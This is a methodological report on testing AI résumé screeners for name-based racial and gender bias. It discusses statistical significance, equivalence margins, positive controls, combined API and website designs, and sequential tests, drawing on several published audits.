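An earlier ranking test led to an argument about statistical significance. In 2024, Bloomberg asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rank eight nearly identical résumés for each of four jobs, 1,000 times per job. Each résumé had a name typical of Asian, Black, Hispanic or white men or women, and the reporters shuffled the order. An unbiased model would put each group first about 12.5% of the time. Bloomberg reported racial bias in every case except GPT-4's rankings for retail manager jobs. For example, it reported that GPT ranked Black women first for a software engineering job only 11% of the time.

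In *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis*, Aline Lerner of interviewing.io, a company that runs mock interviews and introduces engineers to employers, says Bloomberg had not tested its results for statistical significance. She ran a chi-squared test on the published counts to see whether the eight counts differed from 125 by more than chance would explain.

| Job | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analyst | *p* < 0.0001 | *p* = 0.20 |
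| HR specialist | *p* < 0.0001 | *p* = 0.06 |
| Software engineer | *p* = 0.47 | *p* = 0.17 |
| Retail manager | *p* = 0.22 | *p* = 0.67 |

She was right that chance could explain several of the differences Bloomberg reported, including the software engineering example. She also wrote that the data contained no evidence of racial bias, but her own table shows that GPT-3.5 treated the eight groups differently for two of the four jobs, by far more than chance would explain.

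The results for GPT-4 don't rule out bias. Lerner acknowledges in a footnote that a larger sample might have revealed a difference, and estimates that Black candidates ranked first 1.5 percentage points less often in Bloomberg's data. Detecting a shortfall of that size from 12.5% for one group chosen in advance would take about 3,800 rankings (7.85 × 0.125 × 0.875/0.015², calculated here), nearly four times as many as Bloomberg ran for each job.

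The model's gap was larger than the human employers' gap relative to its baseline, although she considers its 1.5 points smaller than their 2.1 points. A group's expected chance of coming first was 12.5%, and a shortfall of 1.5 points is 12% of that. The human employers contacted 25.1% of white-named applicants, and 2.1 points is about 8% of that (calculations added here).

Louis Lippens's *Computer says 'no'* (2024) used a larger sample of 34,560 CV ratings by ChatGPT. According to Rozado's summary, ethnic discrimination was more pronounced than gender discrimination and appeared mainly in jobs with good conditions or high language requirements. Gender bias appeared in jobs atypical for the candidate's gender. An average over all jobs could easily have hidden both patterns.

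### Adding company details

The strongest evidence that a simple task can hide a gap comes from Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave models real IT résumés, changed the names and pronouns, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. The more realistic version added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page.

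The table gives results for seven models, first with the simple prompt and then with details about Meta. Each result is an average over the four instructions, calculated here from the paper's detailed results. A positive gap favours Black names.

| Model | "Yes", simple | Gap, simple | "Yes", Meta | Gap, Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 95% | 0.5 | 80% | 2.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 93% | 0.5 | 83% | 3.8 |
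| Gemma-3 12B | 86% | −0.7 | 53% | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% | 1.9 | 40% | 11.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% | 1.1 | 68% | 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 0.5 | 49% | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 1.1 | 59% | 6.6 |

The gap grew in all seven models. Women also gained an advantage over men, though usually a smaller one. The pattern was similar with details about General Motors and Palantir, and it persisted when Karvonen and Marks removed the passages about diversity from Meta's text.

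The table also shows that the models became more selective, which can widen a gap by itself because more candidates are then close to the cut-off. If Mistral's judgements followed a bell curve, a preference that produced a 1.9-point gap at 87% acceptance would produce a gap of about 3.5 points at 40% (calculated here). The measured gap was 11.6 points, so the company details probably strengthened the preference as well.

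When three models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, the average gaps with Meta's details fell to between 0.2 and 3.8 points. When the prompt also told them to accept only about the top 10% of candidates, the gaps rose again, to between 4.6 and 7.7 points. One of the three was an older Claude model, because Claude Sonnet 4 rejected nearly everyone under the stricter instruction. The written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so an employer who read it would not have noticed the bias.

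Results for Gemini 2.5 Flash suggest that a narrow interval from one task would not help an employer whose task is different. Gao and colleagues measured a gap of 0.37 points in favour of Black names, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.73. Karvonen and Marks tested a preview version of the same model with Meta's details and measured a gap of 8.4 points. Both results may be accurate for the tasks that produced them.

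Karvonen and Marks's estimates are less precise than they look. Most of the tests used 111 résumés and some apparently used 120, all from one field. The intervals in the paper's charts treat results from the four instructions as independent, although the same résumés appear under each. The prompts also lacked a detailed job description, which matters more in real screening than a statement about company culture. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment directly.

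Other studies found less sensitivity to context. The gaps in the teacher study changed only modestly when Gaebler and colleagues altered the school district, the prompt and the materials. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to detect bias in large language models* takes this as a sign that the gaps come from how developers train or align the models. The two findings are compatible, because the teacher study used a job description and a full application, and found gaps, from the start. Once Vohra and Ravikiran had corrected the uneven applications in their hiring test, rewording the prompt made no difference. A company's background material may matter more than the wording of the prompt.

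### The case for API tests

Researchers discovered most of these problems by running tests through an API. Chen and Xiao changed the rule about ties and kept the résumés the same, so they could attribute the disappearance of the 0.39 ratio to that rule. Karvonen and Marks could add a company's details to the same applications and repeat the test. On a chat website, the operator might change the model or the hidden instructions between the two tests being compared.

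Using the API also makes it easier for others to check a result. A tester can name a dated version of a model and publish the exact prompts. Others can rerun a test on a downloadable model even after the company has withdrawn the model from its website. Bone and colleagues published their code and prompts, and their final experiment took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

Martin Lukk's *FairFund-Bench*, a study of charitable aid, found that models favoured minority claimants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran later found no such reversal in hiring, lending or medical triage. They also reran Lukk's materials on the five models they had tested and got effects in the same directions as his, though too imprecise to confirm them. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that something about the aid materials caused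 the reversal.

Testers can also plant a known bias to check whether their method finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran added a disadvantage of 0.50 positions to their triage rankings and measured 0.48. They couldn't distinguish a planted disadvantage of 0.05 positions from zero.

Varying one factor at a time can still mislead when factors interact. A tester who added Meta's details only to prompts that asked for reasoning would have concluded that company context hardly matters. Testing every combination of the factors that seem important is safer. Company details, reasoning and selectivity, each present or absent, give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. About 1,010 pairs per combination would be enough to detect a gap like GPT-3.5-turbo's. The whole test would then take roughly an hour through the API or 540 hours by hand (calculated here from the rates used earlier).

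## When finding no difference is evidence of no bias

A test that finds no gap between names can support three claims. The weakest is that the test found no statistically significant gap. A stronger claim is that the gap is smaller than a stated margin, such as one percentage point. The strongest is that changing the name never changes the screener's decision.

"No significant gap" may only mean that the test was small. In the audit of 300 employers that tested the effect of an arrest record, the 4-point gap wasn't significant, but its 95% interval runs from about −1 to 9 points. Nobody could conclude from this that employers ignore arrest records. (This interval and the other calculations in this section are this report's own, except where a source is named.)

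### Fifty pairs without a difference

Suppose a tester runs 50 pairs by hand, and the two copies get the same decision every time. If the true share of discordant pairs is *d*, the chance that all 50 pairs agree is (1 − *d*)⁵⁰. The one-sided 95% upper bound on *d* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *d*)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so *d* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058

GPT-3.5-turbo's discordance rate was also 5.8%, and it had a clear gap of 2.12 points. At that discordance rate, about one in 20 tests of 50 pairs would find no discordant pairs.

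When a larger test finds no discordant pairs, the upper bound on their share is roughly 3/*n*, or 1% for 300 pairs. The gap can't be larger than the share of discordant pairs, so this result would also put the gap below one percentage point. But few screeners are likely to produce it. Gemma-4-31B's answers changed with the name in only 2.3% of pairs, yet a 300-pair test of it would find no discordant pairs only about once in a thousand tries.

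The bound never reaches zero, so no number of agreeing pairs can prove that a screener treats every pair alike. An employer can guarantee that names make no difference by deleting them before the model reads the application, although other details may still signal race or gender. A screener that treats names identically may still be inconsistent in other ways, as Chen and Xiao found with reworded résumés.

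### The equivalence test

An equivalence test asks whether the gap is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. An ordinary test starts by assuming that there is no gap, so a small sample favours the screener. An equivalence test starts by assuming that the gap is at least as large as the margin, and a screener passes only if the data rule that out. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests:

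1. Fix the margin before collecting any data. Here it is one point in either direction.
2. Run the pairs, then calculate the gap and its standard error.
3. Test whether the gap is below +1 point, at the 5% level.
4. Test whether the gap is above −1 point, also at the 5% level.
5. Conclude that the gap is within the margin only if both tests are significant.

A shortcut that gives the same answer is to check whether the 90% confidence interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate, lies entirely inside the margin. If it does, the screener passes. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests leaves 5% on one side.

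For example, suppose 290 of 5,000 pairs are discordant, with 150 favouring the white name and 140 favouring the Black name. The gap is 10/5,000, or 0.2 points, and the standard error is √290/5,000, or 0.34 points. The 90% interval runs from −0.36 to 0.76 points, so the screener passes.

With a tenth of the data, 29 of 500 pairs might be discordant, split 15 to 14. The gap is again 0.2 points, but the interval now runs from −1.6 to 2.0. The gap isn't significant, but the test was too small to show whether the true gap is small.

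### Five thousand pairs for a one-point margin

To work out the sample size, suppose that the true gap is zero. The screener passes if the estimate falls at least 1.645 standard errors inside both ends of the margin. For 80% power, the estimate may miss 20% of the time, which is 10% at each end. A normal distribution has 10% of its area beyond 1.28 standard deviations on each side, so the margin *m* has to be 1.645 + 1.28 standard errors wide in each direction:

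*m* = (1.645 + 1.28) × √(*d*/*n*), so *n* = 8.56 × *d*/*m*²

With GPT-3.5-turbo's discordance rate and a margin of one point, the test needs *n* = 8.56 × 0.0581/0.01² ≈ 5,000 pairs. At the rates used earlier, that takes about 36 minutes through the API, 200 hours with software on a website, or 333 hours by hand. With fewer than about 1,570 pairs, the interval would extend past the margin even if the measured gap were zero, so the screener would fail.

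The table gives the number of pairs for three discordance rates, again assuming no true gap.

| Margin | 2.3% discordant (Gemma-4-31B) | 5.8% (GPT-3.5-turbo) | 15.2% (Llama-3.1-8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 490 | 1,240 | 3,250 |
| 1 point | 1,950 | 5,000 | 13,000 |
| 0.5 points | 7,800 | 19,900 | 52,100 |

Even a small true gap makes the test much harder to pass. If the true gap is half a point, showing that it is below one point takes about 14,400 pairs at the 5.8% rate, because the gap is only half a point under the limit.

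A gap can be statistically significant and still be within the margin. In the race test by Gao and colleagues, the 95% intervals for nine of the fourteen models lie entirely within one point of zero. Five of those nine had significant gaps, all in favour of Black names. With a margin of half a point, only Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-5.4-mini would pass. These are illustrations, not proper equivalence tests, because the margins were chosen here after the results were known.

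### Who should set the margin

A tester who sets the equivalence margin after seeing the results can always find one that the screener meets. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), a study of language models that grade simulated counselling sessions, handles this problem well. It includes equivalence tests with a margin of half a standard deviation but draws no conclusion about equivalence from them, because nobody had justified that margin in advance as the smallest difference that matters.

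Half a standard deviation would also be a poor margin for a hiring test, because it allows a larger gap when the screener's ratings are noisier. Gemini-slow's repeated ratings of Webster's weak résumé had a standard deviation of 9.8 points, so the margin would be 4.9 points. Its ratings of the strong résumé had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so the margin would be only 0.4.

A margin set as a fixed number of percentage points also has a weakness, because the same gap matters more when fewer applicants advance. A one-point gap could mean that 50% of one group and 49% of the other advance, or that 2% and 1% do, which halves one group's chance relative to the other's. The margin should therefore depend on the selection rate. If the tolerated ratio is 0.98, the margin is one point when 50% advance but only 0.04 points when 2% do. Even if just 0.2% of pairs were discordant, testing that smaller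 margin would take about 107,000 pairs (8.56 × 0.002/0.0004²). Comparing scores, which reveal smaller effects, may be the only practical way to test such a selective screener.

Two common benchmarks are too lenient. The four-fifths rule, which is meant for real applicants with differing qualifications, would allow selection rates of 50% and 40%, a 10-point gap caused only by the name. An AI screener that matches the 2.1-point gap among large American employers still discriminates, though the comparison is useful to an employer deciding whether to replace human screeners.

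Vendors and employers have a reason to prefer wide margins, since doubling the margin cuts the number of pairs needed to a quarter and makes a pass more likely. It seems better for a regulator to set the tolerated ratio after hearing from both applicants and employers, and for the employer to supply its own selection rate. The margin should also take into account the number of people affected. If a screener processes a million applications from Black candidates a year, a gap of one percentage point means 10,000 fewer of those applications would advance. Where no regulator has set a standard, the tester can at least publish the margin and the reasons for it before the test.

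### Opposite gaps that cancel out

An equivalence test of the average gap can miss opposite gaps like those in the *PNAS* study of 98 occupations. If a screener favours women by 3 points in one job and men by 3 points in another, and half of the pairs come from each job, a large enough test will correctly show that the average gap is within one point of zero.

Perplexity's ratings in *Fairness Is Not Enough* may be another example. Women's names scored 1.4 points higher than men's on the finance résumé and 2.3 points higher on the HR résumé, but 2.4 points lower on the fraud résumé. The average is 0.4 points in favour of women, much smaller than any of the three differences. The reversal could be due to chance, since only the finance and HR differences were statistically significant.

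Cancellation can also happen in real hiring. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) summarises Gemma Galdón-Clavell's audit of a public employment agency, which covered about 497,000 candidate and vacancy records from 2017 to 2022. Men and women did about equally well overall, but there were disparities by age, by salary level and between combinations of groups. The audit lacked data on qualifications, so it can't establish what caused these disparities.

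One remedy is to test each job separately, but this takes many pairs. If 20 jobs each get 5,000 pairs, and each job has an 80% chance of passing when there is no gap, the chance that all 20 pass is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 10,200 pairs per job, or 204,000 in total, which is roughly 25 hours of API calls. An alternative that needs fewer pairs is to estimate how much the gap varies between jobs and report that alongside the average, as Kline and colleagues did for firms.

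### Why a null result needs a positive control

A screener that accepts every applicant will pass any test that varies names, however large the test is. So will a screener that can't open the résumé file, or one that ties every candidate, as the models did when Vohra and Ravikiran showed them four copies of one application. To rule out these explanations, a test needs positive controls, which are pairs with a real difference in qualifications that a working screener should detect.

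Webster's second experiment, also in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, shows what can happen without them. He took the three nameless résumés from his first experiment and had the chatbots rate each one for all three jobs. For the HR job, ChatGPT-fast gave the HR résumé 83, the fraud résumé 61 and the finance résumé 24. Grok-fast gave them 92, 92 and 89.

Webster measured how much of the variation in each model's ratings depended on whether the résumé matched the job. The share was 79% for ChatGPT-fast, 7% for Le Chat's slow model and zero for Grok-fast. In the first experiment, Grok-fast had looked like one of the least biased models because it gave every version of the finance and HR résumés a score of 92, whatever the name. He calls this an "Illusion of Neutrality".

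ChatGPT-fast's ratings of men and women differed by only 0.1 to 0.3 points on the three résumés, about as little as Grok-fast's, so a name test alone would barely distinguish the two models. But ChatGPT-fast could clearly tell the candidates apart, which makes its small gaps better evidence of fairness than Grok-fast's. Three résumés are still too few to say much about other applicants. ChatGPT-fast's results also show that a low bias score isn't generally a sign of incompetence.

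Webster's first experiment included a check of whether each model rated the three résumés differently. The differences were significant for all 13 models (*p* < 0.001), but Grok-fast rated the weak résumé only about 3 points below the strong one on average, compared with about 30 points for ChatGPT-fast. A positive control should therefore require a minimum difference in ratings, because a statistically significant difference can be trivially small.

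The control also has to be hard enough. In another test, Webster submitted two résumés from service workers for the finance director job. One described an ordinary career as a waiter and barista. The other was full of financial jargon in absurd contexts, such as overhearing conversations about working capital.

| Model | Ordinary résumé | Résumé with jargon |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-fast | 10 | 10 |
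| Gemini-fast | 10 | 10 |
| Claude-fast | 10 | 30 |
| Copilot-fast | 25 | 45 |
| Le Chat-slow | 10 | 89.5 |
| Grok-fast | 15 | 92 |

Webster takes Grok-fast's 92 as evidence that it matches keywords instead of judging experience, which seems right. But it gave the ordinary résumé a 15, which contradicts his statement that it gave all résumés high scores. If the only positive control had compared a finance manager with a waiter, Grok-fast would have passed by 77 points.

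American rules can miss this kind of failure. As Zhao and Wei explain, the federal guidelines on employee selection recommend evidence of validity in general but require it only when a procedure has adverse impact. A screener that advances everyone has no adverse impact, so it would never trigger the requirement, and it would also get a perfect impact ratio in a New York audit.

### Stronger candidates and equal ones

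Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a more systematic set of controls in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They collected 186 job descriptions from the hiring platform Greenhouse and used language models to write a résumé for each that met exactly the required qualifications. They then made stronger versions by adding one to three preferred qualifications, and weaker versions by removing one to three required ones. This gave them pairs in which one candidate was better qualified by construction.

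Each equal pair consisted of a résumé and a reworded version with the same qualifications but different signals of race and gender. The signals were either names or explicit markers, such as an award from a professional association for a particular group. The models could choose either candidate or decline to choose. A good screener should pick the stronger candidate in an unequal pair and decline to choose in an equal one.

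These are the results for software engineering jobs for six of the nine models:

| Model | Chose the stronger candidate | Declined to choose, unequal pair | Declined to choose, equal pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 3% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 6% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 4% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 4% | 37% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72% | 26% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 12% | 18% |

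Llama-3.3-70B did as well as Claude Sonnet 4 on equal pairs, but it also declined to choose in a quarter of the unequal pairs, so part of its apparent fairness is a general tendency not to choose. That share rose to 57% on real résumés from a Reddit forum, with qualifications altered in the same way. Gemma 3 12B identified the stronger candidates in unequal pairs, but it also usually picked one of two equal candidates.

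Small differences in qualifications were much harder to detect than large ones. When the candidates differed by a single qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the stronger one 87% or 93% of the time, depending on which model had written the résumés, and GPT-4o-mini did so 50% or 59% of the time. When they differed by three, the rates rose to 99% for Claude Sonnet 4 and to 86% or 97% for GPT-4o-mini. For most models, the great majority of errors were failures to choose either candidate, but Llama-3.1-8B usually erred by choosing the weaker one.

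The evidence of demographic bias is how often the models chose each group, since a single choice between two equal candidates could reflect differences in the copies' wording. With explicit signals, the models picked the white man in 14% of equal pairs, compared with an average of 24% for the other groups. When Castleman and colleagues required a choice, the models selected white men least often overall, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. The disparities were smaller or reversed for a German-speaking sales job, which also suggests that an average over jobs can mislead.

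Synthetic résumés make these controls easy to create, but the controls are probably less demanding than real screening. Real candidates seldom have all of a rival's qualifications plus one more, and most of the models did worse on the Reddit résumés. Passing the controls is therefore a minimum requirement.

Positive controls need few pairs if the difference between the candidates is large. If a screener picks the stronger candidate in all 30 of 30 pairs, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its success rate is 0.05^(1/30), or about 90%. Thirty pairs take about two hours by hand. A screener with a true success rate of 99% would get all 30 right only about 74% of the time, so a tester might allow one mistake and accept a slightly lower bound.

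### An audit that tried to provoke bias

Vasileios Pavlopoulos combined several of these safeguards in *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), an audit of three current models. According to Zhao and Wei, the audit consisted of 30,384 evaluations, with positive controls, equivalence tests and prompts designed to stress the models. The positive control confirmed that the models responded to real differences between candidates. Pavlopoulos then tried to provoke bias by weakening the candidates, loosening the instructions and adding the "culture fit" language that employers use.

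The effects of race and gender were very small and stayed small under all these conditions. This is much stronger evidence than a single non-significant result, because the models had distinguished between candidates and had several opportunities to discriminate. But even an audit this large may not be precise for every comparison. If divided evenly among three models, its 30,384 evaluations make 5,064 pairs per model. That is about enough to test one gap in yes-or-no decisions against a one-point margin at GPT-3.5-turbo's discordance rate. Splitting the pairs among several cues and prompts leaves fewer for each.

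There were two exceptions. The models preferred candidates who seemed more experienced, but most of this preference came from how the résumés were built, and only a modest effect remained when the prompt was casual. The open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, reacted to a few explicit signals of minority status.

Karvonen and Marks, by contrast, found gaps of up to 11.6 points after adding a company's details and a description of its culture. The two studies used different models and materials, so it's unclear whether newer models are less sensitive to such language or Pavlopoulos's prompts didn't trigger the effect. An employer could find out by running both sets of prompts on the model it plans to use.

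## Designs that combine both kinds of test

If an employer's managers use a chat website, a two-stage design can use the API for the work that needs many runs and the website for a smaller check of whether the results hold there. (Calculations in this section without a named source are this report's own.)

### An API scan, then a website check

The first stage is a large API test of all the jobs and cues that matter to the employer. It shows which jobs and cues have the largest gaps, and it estimates the discordance rate, which determines how many pairs the second stage needs. The second stage tests new pairs for the jobs and cues with the largest gaps on the website, or on the hiring product if the employer uses one. It should also include some pairs from the other jobs, because the website could have a gap that the API lacks.

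*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) similarly recommends that auditors who use software to test a copy of a chatbot at least run a small manual audit of the real one to check that the two behave alike. A small audit is a weak check for name gaps. With 100 pairs and GPT-3.5-turbo's discordance rate of 5.8%, the standard error is 2.4 points, so the gaps measured in the copy and the real chatbot could easily match or differ by chance.

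The second stage needs new pairs because the first stage selects the largest estimated gaps, which tend to be inflated by luck. Suppose an employer has 20 kinds of job, the true gap is 1 point in all of them, and each API estimate has a standard error of 1 point. The largest of the 20 estimates will be about 2.9 points on average. Putting the same pairs through the website wouldn't remove all of this luck, since some of it comes from the particular résumés and names, which would be the same in both stages.

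Retesting only the discordant pairs would be much worse. Gao and colleagues found 1,396 of them for GPT-3.5-turbo, and the pairs favouring the white name outnumbered the others by 510. If the website gave exactly the same answers, the retest would show a gap of 37 percentage points (510/1,396), when the gap across all pairs was 2.12 points.

### The combined estimate

The API can also make the website result more precise. The tester puts the new pairs through both routes and compares their API gap with the API gap in a large sample of the same kind of application:

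combined gap = web gap + *w* × (API gap in the large sample − API gap on the web pairs)

Suppose 200 pairs have a gap in favour of white names of 4 points on the website and 3 points through the API, while the gap in the large API sample is 2 points. The gap seems to be larger in these 200 pairs than usual, so the website gap is probably a little too high as well. With a weight *w* of 0.8, the combined gap is 4 + 0.8 × (2 − 3) = 3.2 points.

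Statisticians call this a control variate. Machine learning researchers call it prediction-powered inference, with the API result serving as an easily obtained prediction of the website result. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that survey researchers have long used equivalent formulas.

The combined gap estimates the website's gap, even if the API's gap is very different. If both samples are random draws from the same pool, the two API gaps differ only by chance, so the correction averages zero. Pooling the API pairs with the website pairs would pull the estimate toward the API's gap. If the tester chose the job for its large API gap, the large API sample also has to be new, because reusing the first-stage pairs would bias the correction with the chance error that helped make that gap look large.

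Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, work out how much precision the method adds. For each pair, take the difference between the two copies on the website (+1, 0 or −1) and the same difference through the API, and let *r* be the correlation between them. With the best weight and a very large API sample, the variance falls to (1 − *r*²) times its original size, so *n* website pairs are worth *n*/(1 − *r*²). For 200 pairs:

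- at *r* = 0.8, 200/(1 − 0.64) = 556 pairs
- at *r* = 0.3, 200/(1 − 0.09) = 220 pairs

With an API sample of 5,000 pairs, the first figure falls to 520.

The best weight is about equal to *r* when both routes have the same discordance rate. The original version of the method, in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), always uses a weight of 1. With equal discordance rates, this weight helps only if *r* is above 0.5. At *r* = 0.3, it would reduce the precision of 200 pairs to that of 143.

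Estimating the weight from the data also has drawbacks. Mani and colleagues show that for normally distributed data, the method improves on the website pairs alone only if *r* exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.07 for 200 pairs and 0.24 for 20. Yes-or-no decisions are far from normally distributed. At a discordance rate of 5.8%, 200 pairs contain about 12 discordant ones, and the weight depends almost entirely on those. Using the same pairs to estimate both the weight and the gap also tends to make the confidence interval too narrow. The remedy is to split the pairs in half, use each half's weight to correct the other half's gap, and average the two results.

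### When the correlation is low

For yes-or-no decisions with a small gap, the correlation comes down to how many discordant pairs the two routes share:

*r* ≈ (pairs favouring the same name on both routes − pairs favouring opposite names) / √(discordant on website × discordant through API)

If each route has 12 discordant pairs out of 200, an *r* of 0.8 requires about ten pairs to be discordant on both routes and favour the same name each time, while an *r* of 0.3 requires about four.

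The overlap will be small if most discordance is due to chance. A pair that is discordant through the API only because results vary from run to run is no more likely than other pairs to be discordant on the website, even if both routes have the same average gap. If chance accounts for half the variance of the per-pair differences on each route, and the lasting effects of the names are identical, then *r* is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, and 200 pairs give as much precision as 267 otherwise would.

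The tester can remove most of the chance variation on the API side by running each of the web pairs through the API many times and averaging the results. In this example, *r* would rise towards √0.5 = 0.71, and the 200 pairs would give as much precision as up to 400 pairs tested on the website alone. Removing the website's chance variation would require repeated website runs, which are more expensive than API runs.

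Even if scores on the two routes are strongly correlated, the score differences within pairs may not be. Chen and colleagues note that the correlation between differences can be much higher or lower than the correlation between the underlying measurements. The website and the API could rank candidates almost identically, yet changing the name could affect different résumés on each. Nobody seems to have published the correlation between differences for résumé screening, so a tester should plan as if it were low.

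### Résumés near the cut-off

Another way to save trials is to test applications near the cut-off, where a name is most likely to change the decision. Suppose a fifth of applicants are near the cut-off, and among them 20% of pairs are discordant and the gap is 8 points. Among the other applicants, 1% of pairs are discordant and the gap is 0.25 points. The gap for all applicants is then 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 1.8 points.

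A random sample of applicants needs about 1,160 pairs to detect the 1.8-point gap, while a test of close cases needs about 245 to detect the 8-point gap among them. But the 8-point gap applies to only a fifth of applicants, and a report that left this out would overstate the overall gap more than fourfold.

The tester can keep part of the saving by sampling both groups and weighting each group's results by its share of applicants. With about half the pairs from each group, the tester needs roughly 700 pairs to detect the 1.8-point gap in this example. The API can find the close cases with little effort, although the website may use a different cutoff.

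Software can also choose the most informative queries as the test proceeds. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) describes a method that needed about a tenth as many queries as ordinary sampling in two fairness audits, one of hate-speech detection and one of guessing people's professions. It is unclear whether the method would reduce queries as much in a name test, where most pairs show no difference.

### Stopping early

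An ordinary significance test produces far too many false alarms if testers check the results as they go and stop once the gap is significant, because each check adds another chance of one. Testers who work by hand are tempted to do this.

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that lets the tester check the results after every pair. The tester starts with an imaginary $1 and bets on which name the tool will favour in each pair. If the tester bets 36% of the money on the white name, the money is multiplied by 1.36 when the tool favours that name and by 0.64 when it favours the Black name. It stays the same when the tool favours neither. The tester declares a gap if the money ever reaches $20. If there is no gap, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20, however often the tester checks.

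For GPT-3.5-turbo, whose discordant pairs split 68 to 32, a 36% bet is close to ideal. The money would reach $20 after about 44 discordant pairs on average, or 755 pairs in total, compared with 1,010 for the fixed-size test with 80% power. A real tester doesn't know the split in advance, so the method adjusts the bets based on the results so far, which takes extra pairs.

Chugg and colleagues compared the betting test with ordinary tests on credit, census and insurance data. Repeating an ordinary test without a correction gave many false alarms, and the betting test usually finished sooner than repeated tests with a correction. The betting test can also check whether a gap exceeds a chosen margin. It stays valid if the model changes during the test, which is useful on a website.

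Early stopping saves the most when the gap is large. If there is no gap, the test usually runs until the budget is gone. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) warns that the stopping point varies from run to run, which can make results harder to reproduce. A test that stops as soon as the evidence looks strong also tends to overstate the gap. The tester should therefore decide beforehand whether to use the second stage for a sequential test or for a precise estimate.

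Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, extend the betting approach to auditors who also choose each new case based on earlier results. Their tests sometimes needed only 20 observations to reach a conclusion about whether some group of cases falls below a performance threshold. But as they point out, searching for failures can't measure average performance, and for the same reason it can't measure an average gap.

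### Pooling small tests of many employers

A regulator may want to know which of several hundred employers use a biased screener, but may be able to send each only a few applications. *Reasonable Doubt* (Kline and Walters, 2021) shows how the results from all the employers can help interpret the result from one.

An earlier version, *Audits as Evidence* (2019), gives an example based on Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment. An employer receives two applications with white names and two with Black names, and calls back only the two white ones. If race made no difference, two callbacks would fall this way one time in six, which is weak evidence. But in the whole experiment, 34% of the jobs with two callbacks showed this pattern, and at most 56% of the jobs with two callbacks did not discriminate. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this employer does not discriminate is at most:

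(1/6 × 0.56)/0.34 = 0.27

In a newer experiment the corresponding limit was 15%. Kline and Walters estimated that about 17% of the employers in that experiment discriminated by race, and that sending ten applications per job would identify 7 to 10% of them while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.2% of the others. Among 1,000 employers, the test would correctly flag at least 12, wrongly flag fewer than two, and miss more than 150 that discriminate. These results could help decide which employers to investigate, but they can't show that an employer doesn't discriminate.

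The method could work for AI screeners that outsiders can reach only through job applications. But it assumes that employers are separate draws from one population, and hundreds of employers might use the same few models. It also treats callbacks as independent chance events, which is a poor assumption if a screener always gives the same answer to the same text. If a tester has direct access to a screener, running more pairs is simpler and more informative.

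### A product check that never ran

In *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, Lo (2026) planned a two-stage audit of AI housing recommendations. The API stage made 9,945 calls to three models from OpenAI and Anthropic and cost $57.01. Each call gave the model a renter's request and a set of New York listings, usually 120, and asked for the best five. Some versions added a white-sounding name, a Black-sounding name or a mention of a housing voucher. Of 48 planned comparisons between these versions, one was significant after correction, and it showed a small benefit to voucher holders.

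Lo planned a second stage but did not run it, so the audit contains no evidence about the products it would have tested, which were ChatGPT with search, Perplexity and the Gemini app. This stage would have compared only requests with and without a voucher, so it could not have checked the result for names. It would have been small, with 20 scenarios × 2 versions × 3 products = 120 searches, or about four hours by hand at two minutes each.

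Lo had good reason to put the API first, because a housing product searches for its own listings. If it leaves out a cheap apartment, a tester can't tell whether the model ranked it low or the search never found it. The audit's conclusions are appropriately limited to ranking a fixed list. A product check could still have indicated whether the same problems appear in ordinary use.

### Automated browsing

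Software that operates the website can enlarge the second stage, but it still needs human help. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of privacy risks in five commercial AI agents, automated the websites because the APIs lacked the long-term memory under study. A person had to complete the CAPTCHAs and two-factor checks for each account before the software could take over. The software then had to type into Replika one character at a time and reread Gemini's answers until they stopped changing, to avoid saving incomplete ones.

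The companies' terms are a bigger obstacle. Anthropic's consumer terms prohibit access "through automated or non-human means" without an API key or explicit permission. OpenAI's business terms prohibit customers from extracting data except as permitted through its APIs. Wang and colleagues have released their browsing tool, so the technical barrier is low, but a tester who uses it without permission may lose the accounts halfway through a test. Asking the company first or doing the second stage by hand is safer.

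### Access from providers

The company that runs a chatbot can have both realism and a large sample. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI studied how ChatGPT responds to users with different names. They took the first message of real chats, generated new answers as if the user had another name, and had a language model compare the answers. The study covered six models and millions of chats.

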